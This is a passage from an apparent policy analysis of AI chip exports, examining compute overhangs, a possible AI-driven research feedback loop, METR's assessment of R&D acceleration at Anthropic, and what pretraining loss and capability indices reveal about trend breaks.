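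The buyer would probably recover some of the lost ground but not all of it. According to AI Impacts, a successful model helps its developer build the next one by bringing in revenue and investment, attracting researchers and providing experience in training models. A laboratory that fell behind would have missed some of these benefits. Full catch-up was also uncommon in other technologies, though Chinese laboratories are better prepared for it than most industries were.

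The objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. Suppose the buyer's compute doubles each year under the ban but would otherwise have quadrupled, while its methods improve sixfold a year either way. The shortfall then doubles every year. Closing it all at once would add less than three months' worth of progress after one year of the ban, but a little over a year's worth after five. A government that expects to lift the ban eventually could therefore argue for lifting it soon.

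But even a buyer that recovered completely would only reach the capability it would have had without the ban, and it would have been less capable until then. The ban therefore does harm through the overhang only if reaching that capability abruptly is worse than reaching it early. It could be worse if the burst of progress shortens the period when AI is close to being dangerous. AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable then, because safety researchers have better models to study and governments know more about what they face. Larsen and colleagues, writing about limits on training, reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier.

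The objection also supports part of the case for restrictions. Anyone who believes that ending a ban would cause a dangerous burst must accept that a large enough sale could cause one today, because in both cases the buyer suddenly gains a lot of computing power. Both concerns are reasons to release chips slowly, and Larsen and colleagues note that a limit need not cause a burst if governments or developers lift it gradually. For chip exports, that could mean a yearly quota that rises on a published schedule, which would also keep a buyer from receiving several years' worth of chips at once.

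## Whether more computing power could set off faster AI research

The estimates so far assume that methods improve about sixfold a year regardless of the supply of chips. More chips could raise that rate, because a laboratory can use them to test more ideas and to run AI systems that do research. *Research compute* is compute spent in these ways rather than on the final training run. The resulting discoveries improve the laboratory's next models. If those models do research faster still, one delivery of chips could start an acceleration that continues without further deliveries.

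### How the loop works

Suppose a laboratory's AI system can write code, design experiments and interpret the results. When new chips arrive, the laboratory runs more copies of the system and tests more of their ideas. One idea is a better training method, which the laboratory uses to train a model that is a better researcher than the last, without needing more chips. Copies of the new model find the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the extreme case, a "software intelligence explosion", in which better software alone compresses several years of AI progress into one.

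The loop accelerates only if each improvement increases the speed of research by a larger factor than it increases the amount of research needed for the next improvement. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the laboratory's research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling requires 1.3 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.3/1.5, or about 87%, as long, and progress speeds up. If each doubling requires 1.7 times as much research, it takes about 13% longer than the last, and progress slows down.

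Outsiders could easily mistake the early stages of a loop that meets the condition for an unusually good year of research. When efficiency grows sixfold a year, it doubles about every four and a half months. If each doubling took 13% less time than the one before, five doublings would take about 18 months instead of 23.

For this reason, the loop leads more naturally to a trend break than to a discontinuity. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on a model by Davidson, estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can do a fifth of the tasks in the economy to AI that can do all of them. The median estimate is about three years and the aggressive estimate is about six months, but the model assumes that capability improves continuously.

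In a slower version of the loop, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a yearly rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. A buyer with little AI revenue can skip this step if its government pays for the chips.

### Labour and compute

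How much extra chips speed up research depends on what else research needs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a simple model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, states as

P ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

P is the pace of software progress, L is research labour by people or AI, and C is research compute. Ten times the compute with the same labour raises the pace by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8. Ten times the labour with the same compute raises it by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Ten times both raises it tenfold, because the two exponents add up to one.

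A shipment of chips speeds up research more at a laboratory with better models. If people do all the research, ten times as many chips make it 2.8 times as fast. If AI does the research, the laboratory can use the new chips to run both experiments and more AI researchers, which could make research up to ten times as fast. The actual speedup would be smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others.

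A tenfold pace would not last, because the laboratory would use up the easier ideas ten times as fast. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic efficiency gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a laboratory's research effort (labour and compute, combined as in the formula) normally grows threefold a year, just enough to keep its methods improving at a steady rate. If its effort suddenly rises tenfold on top of that growth, its methods are about 1.8 years ahead of schedule a year later. The lead never exceeds 2.1 years, the time in which effort would have grown tenfold anyway. A 2.8-fold rise puts its methods nearly nine months ahead after a year and eventually about eleven months ahead.

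These figures leave out the feedback from AI systems that get better at AI research. Without that feedback, using ten times as many chips for research would improve capability about as much as using them for a larger training run, but more slowly. A laboratory could not use the same chips for both at once. If the feedback were strong, the lead would keep growing.

### When scarce compute caps the pace

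Greenblatt's formula lets labour replace compute without limit. A million times the labour would make progress 2,000 times as fast with no additional chips, which is hard to believe if each idea still needs an experiment that takes a week on a large cluster. Economists have a more general formula for inputs that replace each other poorly:

P = (0.55 × L^(−s) + 0.45 × C^(−s))^(−1/s)

L and C are multiples of today's labour and compute. The larger s is, the less one input can make up for a shortage of the other. As s approaches zero, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. For any s above zero, scarce compute caps the pace no matter how many AI researchers there are. The table shows the pace with today's compute.

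| Research labour | Pace if labour can replace compute without limit | Pace if s = 0.4 | Pace if s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 6.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2,000 times | 7.3 times | 2.2 times |

The results in the first two columns are similar for a tenfold increase in labour but very different for a millionfold increase. Measuring how much AI helps researchers today will therefore be of little use for predicting how far the feedback loop could go.

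Davidson accepts that a fixed stock of chips must limit the pace at some point, but doubts that the limit would prevent a very fast change. The slides list a shortage of compute for experiments among the reasons for a slower change, but still include a guess that superintelligence would more likely than not follow within twelve months of AI being able to do every task in the economy. One reason to expect a fairly high limit is that good researchers get more from the same compute by testing ideas on smaller models, catching errors before a run and stopping hopeless runs early. However, small experiments can miss methods whose benefits depend on scale, and these may account for much of the past gain in efficiency, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

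People usually cite the limit compute puts on AI research as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but this limit also makes chip sales matter more. If labour is plentiful and compute is the constraint, the pace of research is proportional to compute, so a buyer with ten times the chips could go ten times as fast. Refusing to sell chips would matter less if AI researchers could make up for any shortage. A government that is confident compute is the constraint can worry less about one laboratory pulling far ahead with the chips it has, but it has more reason to care who gets the next ones.

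### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

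METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

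When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make part of the acceleration a measurement error. It could also mean that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

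Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. The missing parts include the reasons for the 80% figure and, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this without the analysis, which would also help to show how high the cap is.

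Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company published a document saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below double and considered a higher figure plausible. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

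### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the change AI caused. Methods in turn depend on both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during a year of faster progress, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

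Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation assumes that AI did most of the work and that research compute grew no faster than before, so it is not independent evidence for either assumption. Employees' estimates of their own productivity are also a weak check. One possible distortion METR (2026) listed in a July note is that researchers may write code with no research value because writing it with AI is fun.

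Greenblatt had treated a much smaller figure as a warning sign. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts a speed-up as fourfold only if AI help is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely at the time, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true. By the formula above, a fourfold speed-up would make software progress 2.1 times as fast.

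Controlled measurements so far cover only small pieces of AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models to use. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This shows quick improvement from one model to the next on a task with an easily measured result, but not how much either model helps compared with having no AI, or how much either would help someone decide what to study.

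### Two other explanations

Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible laboratory also gives them more compute. If labour and research compute both rise by a factor of K, the pace rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45. Labour then accounts for 55% of the increase, measured logarithmically, and compute for the other 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% still unexplained. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because training runs and experiments are separate uses of chips.

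Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, without figures for the actual growth. The inference assumes that additional compute always costs the same, but Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from paying customers. If the cost rose as Anthropic added compute, the company would add less and AI's share would be larger. But Tadepalli calculates that the share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

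*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows that the company had plenty of compute it could reallocate. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But these totals don't separate out spending on research. Steady fourfold annual growth would also have contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so compute could help explain an acceleration only if research compute grew faster than before.

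For export policy, the division of credit matters less than what would have happened without the extra chips. If AI made researchers three times as productive and the laboratory also tripled its research compute, its software would improve three times as fast. With the same AI and no extra compute, it would improve 1.8 times as fast. On Tadepalli's account, limiting a laboratory's chips would therefore slow the loop considerably but not stop it.

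In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that the data show AI speeding up AI research. The blogger noted that OpenAI's scores on the public capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI systems doing research, because the AI agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores show a similar acceleration in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

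This fits METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration. It would also explain why the figure is lower when all developers are included, since OpenAI's faster progress was already part of the earlier rate. METR's claim is about what keeps the pace high now, and the evidence for that is not public. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could suggest a single step up at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this reading hard to defend. Including those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

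Anthropic's scores over the next year should help show which explanation is right. OpenAI's scores rose in a roughly straight line after its break, and Anthropic's should do the same if reasoning training explains its break. If better AI is speeding up AI research in a self-reinforcing loop, Anthropic's scores should curve upwards. A straight line would not prove nostalgebraist right, because such a loop could also produce one if new ideas became harder to find and this cancelled the gains from better AI.

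### Whether AI can yet do the research itself

METR's estimate does not mean that AI can already do research on its own. Over the past year, AI agents have made progress on many research tasks whose results are easy to verify, and some people see this as a sign that AI will soon fully automate AI research.

According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, such tests cover only narrow tasks, and early evidence from two case studies suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. Two case studies are limited evidence, but they examine the kind of work that the full loop would require.

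AI could still greatly speed up research at Anthropic despite this weakness. Researchers spend much of their time writing and debugging code, which AI can do without having good ideas of its own. Tadepalli quotes one Anthropic employee as saying that code was no longer a bottleneck and only ideas and compute were. If that is typical, people still supply the ideas, and the loop is only partly closed. Once AI had taken over nearly all the coding, further gains would have to come from better ideas or more compute.

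Forecasters who take METR's estimate at face value expect AI to close the gap soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the estimate implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their forecast depends heavily on the 80% figure, and therefore on evidence that they have not seen either.

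### A buyer with many chips and weaker models

Chinese laboratories have far less compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that such a shortage makes experiments harder to run. By Greenblatt's formula, a Chinese laboratory with as much research labour as an American one but a tenth of the research compute would progress at about 35% of the American pace. If a chip sale doubled its research compute, that would rise to about 48%. Its actual progress would be faster in both cases, because it can also read what others publish and copy their methods.

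As long as the buyer's models are too weak to do much research, it gets the smaller benefit, in which ten times the chips makes research 2.8 times as fast. It cannot start the full loop just by running more copies of these models, since many copies of a model without good ideas may only produce variations on the same failure. In this situation a chip sale leads to steadily faster research, and the loop gives little support to premise 1.

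That can change while the chips are still in use. Graylin says the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind the American ones. If AI that can do most of the research appears in American laboratories in 2027, a Chinese equivalent might follow soon, and a buyer could then move chips from serving customers to research within days. Additional compute would then have its full effect on research, because it could run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. The government would have approved the sale based on what the buyer's models could do at the time, but the danger depends on what they can do later.

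Theft could shorten the wait further. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. A country with a large stock of chips could then run the whole research loop immediately, even if it had never had a strong model of its own, while one with few chips could run only a few copies of the AI researcher and test few of their ideas. In that case, a buyer with many chips and weak models is more dangerous than its public record suggests. Both better security at American laboratories and tighter limits on chip sales would reduce the risk.

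A foreign government would also find this kind of acceleration hard to detect. METR needed eleven weeks of inside access to estimate the pace at a company that had invited it in, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic has proposed that developers regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, which would give earlier warning. But a Chinese laboratory has no obligation to publish that figure, and the US government could not easily check it. The government could eventually detect faster progress from the models the buyer released, but a laboratory that kept its best models for its own research could be several rounds ahead of what it had released.

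## What the AI record since 2023 shows

Developers have increased their compute many times since 2023, so the models they released are a test of premise 1. Outsiders had only benchmark scores to judge these models by until late 2026, when OpenAI (in November) and Anthropic (in December) published the pretraining loss of a long series of their models, including a few they had not released. Comparing loss with benchmark scores helps distinguish what bigger and better pretraining achieved from what developers added afterwards.

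### The acceleration of 2024

AI improved fairly slowly in the year after GPT-4. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 on Epoch AI's capability index, and the best model of June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 130. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen steadily by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by about 90%, at roughly the time reasoning models arrived.

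Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier models and checked how well it predicted the later ones. Progress sped up on three measures: the capability index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for these three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

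The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and progress on it did not speed up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest, so the acceleration may have been narrower than the index suggests.

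The initial step was 7.5 points, or about fifteen months of progress at the old pace. In December 2024, the full version of o1 scored 142.7, while the best new model without reasoning training scored 135.2. AI Impacts' ten-year minimum would have required a gap of 60 points. The total gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the top-scoring model of June 2026, was 36 points.

The step from GPT-4o to o1 came from reinforcement learning and from the extra computation o1 performs before it answers. The two models have almost the same pretraining loss, so a larger pretraining run did not cause it. Compute contributed, but only because OpenAI had found a new way to use it.

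DeepSeek's models show how quickly others could copy the method. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek made by giving V3 reasoning training, scored 139.7 less than a month later. That was four points more than o1-preview had scored four months earlier, and DeepSeek achieved it under American chip controls.

Part of the break may also reflect OpenAI's earlier priorities. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, points out that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not more capable. If so, the 6 points a year understate what developers could have achieved, and the later acceleration looks larger than it was.

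### What a bigger pretraining run did for GPT-4.5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4o and, like it, had no reasoning training. Comparing the two is the closest public evidence to a direct test of what more pretraining compute does by itself. The table gives figures from Kaplan's charts, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, a Chinese technology site, 2026). The scores are on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, which is close to Epoch AI's for older models but gives higher scores for recent ones.

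| OpenAI model | Released | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people because it scored below o1, which was already available, and 12 points below o3, which came out two months later. Kaplan uses the comparison to argue against limits based on loss. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

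But o3 had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 did not, so GPT-4o is the fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and about 9 points higher on Epoch AI's. OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-4.5 used, but the gain looks like ordinary scaling. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, ten times the compute with the same methods adds roughly 8 points on Epoch AI's index, so GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected if it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4o.

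So a large increase in pretraining compute improved capability but didn't cause a sudden jump. A government that had sold OpenAI the chips would have seen a model about eight months ahead of the old trend, which reasoning models had already overtaken. The table also shows how much a developer could gain without a larger pretraining run, since the score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed.

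### How far Mythos was ahead

Claude Mythos, from April 2026, may be a more recent example of a jump in capability caused by size. Its price was about five times that of Anthropic's earlier models, and outside commentators inferred from this that it was about five times as large.

Todd noted soon after the release of Mythos that Epoch AI had not published an official score for it. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic made generally available in June. It has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, 0.250 on Anthropic's scale. Fable 5 scores 162.5. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, would have reached 161.7 by June. The 0.8-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the score, so Fable 5 was on the trend for the field as a whole.

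Fable 5 was further ahead of Anthropic's other models. Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, scored 157.7, nearly 5 points lower, which equals about four months of progress at the current pace. Size could account for the whole gap, since Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of between 5 and 6 points if a model five times as large used five times the compute. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores also overlap slightly, so part of the gap may be chance. In late July, about six weeks after Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which almost closed the gap with a score of 161.6.

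METR's assessment treated Anthropic's progress since late 2025 as a faster trend, without a separate step (a one-time jump) for Mythos. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, redraws METR's chart in several ways to see how much this choice matters. With a step at Mythos, the later trend is 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. If the change in slope starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to learn to use it, the figure is 1.69. A step therefore accounts for some of the apparent acceleration, but most of it remains.

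METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but dprkay suggests that Mythos could still have been ahead because of its size. It may have used about as much compute as Anthropic's long-run trend predicted, while the Opus models released around the same time used less. In that case, Mythos was bigger than those models even though Anthropic's compute had not grown unusually fast. dprkay also warns that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

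A model's gain in one ability can also be larger than its gain on a general index. Mythos caused alarm because of its hacking ability, and its lead in hacking could be much longer than its four-month lead on an average of many benchmarks. This suggests that a chip buyer who trained a model several times larger than its predecessor would get one that was noticeably better and perhaps dangerous in one area, but that a smaller model with better methods might match its overall score within months.

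### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The strongest evidence for a recent break of any kind is in the loss figures that Pachocki published on November 22, 2026. They cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of internal OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of training. In Cotra and Denain's fit of two straight lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

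Loss fell as much in nine months at the new rate as in five years at the old one. This is a trend break rather than a discontinuity, because the fall was spread over several models. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, uncertainty about each next token fell from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally likely options to about 2.1. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's by about as much as GPT-4.5's was below GPT-4o's.

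The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, which was larger. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining during the last two of those years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a new model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once.

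In gw's account, OpenAI first fixed its pretraining problems, then applied two years of accumulated improvements, and finally used its compute overhang in several training runs of increasing size. The largest runs usually take three or four months, and gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for these runs if they overlapped. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone proposing another cause should first show why this one is not enough.

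A rough calculation suggests that steady growth in effective compute could be enough to explain the fall in pretraining loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-4.5 had ten times the effective compute of GPT-4o, then each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.028. The field's effective compute has been growing about 25-fold a year, which gives about five tenfold increases between GPT-4 and Astra. Five such increases would lower the loss by 0.14, which is how much it fell from GPT-4o to Astra. The match is partly luck, because the 25-fold rate includes improvements in reinforcement learning that do not affect pretraining loss. But growth of only 12-fold a year would still account for more than three-quarters of the fall. OpenAI may therefore have only returned to where steady progress would have put it.

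Anthropic's figures support this explanation because its pretraining had not stalled for as long as OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year on average. By November it had fallen at about the same rate to 0.237 for the best released model, and at about twice that rate to 0.225 for the best internal one. The ratio would be larger if the fast period were taken to start earlier. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat years (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

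Better methods are part of gw's explanation too, but they could also have arrived faster than before. Research at OpenAI may have sped up in 2025, perhaps with help from AI, but the timing makes that help an unlikely cause of the break itself. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up in models than better methods for later training. If so, AI agents would have had to speed up research well before the end of 2025 to affect the February 2026 models. They could more easily have contributed to the autumn models.

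The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test data. Models trained on similar code may also be better at predicting code from a single company, so the figures might exaggerate how much better the new models predict text in general.

The way models divide text into tokens may also distort the published figures. OpenAI switched to a new scheme with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. If they don't, they would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because a token in the new scheme tends to cover more text and is therefore harder to predict. That could make the early years look too flat and the ratio of seven too high, but it could not produce a steep fall two years after the switch.

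These explanations imply different results for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used the compute and ideas it had in reserve. If AI is speeding up its research, the fast decline should continue or steepen. The unreleased November model shows no slowdown yet, but one model is too little evidence to judge by. For now, catch-up seems the most likely main cause, because it explains the flat years and the timing, and because Anthropic's curve bends less.

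If that is right, OpenAI is the best recent example of a laboratory using a compute overhang, and it partly supports premise 1. It had plenty of chips and a stock of unused ideas, and it improved its pretraining at several times the earlier rate. But it needed the ideas as well as the chips, since it had been among the world's largest owners of compute throughout the two years in which its loss did not change.

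### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Despite the sevenfold acceleration in pretraining, neither Epoch AI's index nor the METR Capability Index shows a break in trend in early 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April 2026. Between the two releases, OpenAI lowered its loss to roughly the level of GPT-4.5, yet the gain of just over 5 points was almost exactly the gain expected from the existing trend over four and a half months.

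The mismatch is large over a longer period. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, about five times as much. At the same ratio of points to loss, the score would have risen by 50 points even without any progress in reinforcement learning, but it rose by 27.

In a December 5 note reported by Techkoll, three METR researchers proposed that the explanation lies in how well different models use additional output tokens, the text a model writes before and while it answers. One model may use ten thousand tokens to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, while another gains little after the first thousand. A developer can improve this skill through reinforcement learning without changing the pretraining loss. Both indices allow models to write long outputs.

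The balance between the two kinds of progress may then have shifted. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's scores rose because its models learned to use more tokens, while pretraining did not improve. In 2026 pretraining contributed more and the use of more tokens presumably contributed less, so the total kept rising at about the old rate. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports. The explanation fits the step from GPT-4o to o3 well, but nobody has shown that the gain from using more tokens slowed in 2026 by the amount needed to keep the overall rate steady.

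The indices may also be poor at detecting a break. dprkay suggests that they tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks around what the latest models can do, and developers then train models to do well on them. Measurement is also getting harder, as METR staff acknowledged in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The same fall in loss need not always raise an index by the same number of points, since reasoning training may already have supplied some of the abilities that a better pretrained model would otherwise have gained.

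Anyone watching for a sudden advance therefore needs to track both loss and capability scores. Pachocki argues for loss because it does not max out as benchmark scores do, and because a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan replies that loss indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, for example by changing how they end a training run, since customers never use the raw pretrained model. Understating a model's capability score is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

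Even an honestly reported loss figure is not enough to determine which abilities a model has. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Results from the smaller experiments also suggest that loss is not a reliable guide to specific abilities.

### How much of the progress came from compute

In his December essay, Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. As evidence, he discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Many took far less. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

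Anthropic had expected its training runs to grow faster. In a March 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP but that future models would be much bigger. Kaplan now thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. The disclosure matters for regulation because laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10^25.

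This is good evidence against one version of premise 1, in which dangerous abilities appear only when a single training run reaches some enormous size. Claude models gained more than 45 points on Anthropic's index between the Sonnet generation of early 2024 and Fable 5.2, and most of the recent ones stayed below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But we cannot infer from them what would happen at 10^28 FLOP, and Mythos, the model most relevant to a jump, may have exceeded the threshold.

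Kaplan adds that compute is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and produce artificial training data. The disclosure therefore means that the size of the final run is a poor guide to what developers can achieve with a stock of chips, not that chips have stopped mattering.

An experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), provides independent evidence about what "algorithmic progress" consists of. Patel and Han took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the latest collections, researchers searched the whole web and used trained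 filters to pick the text that would help a model most.

Patel and Han then trained small models on many combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could have one without the other.

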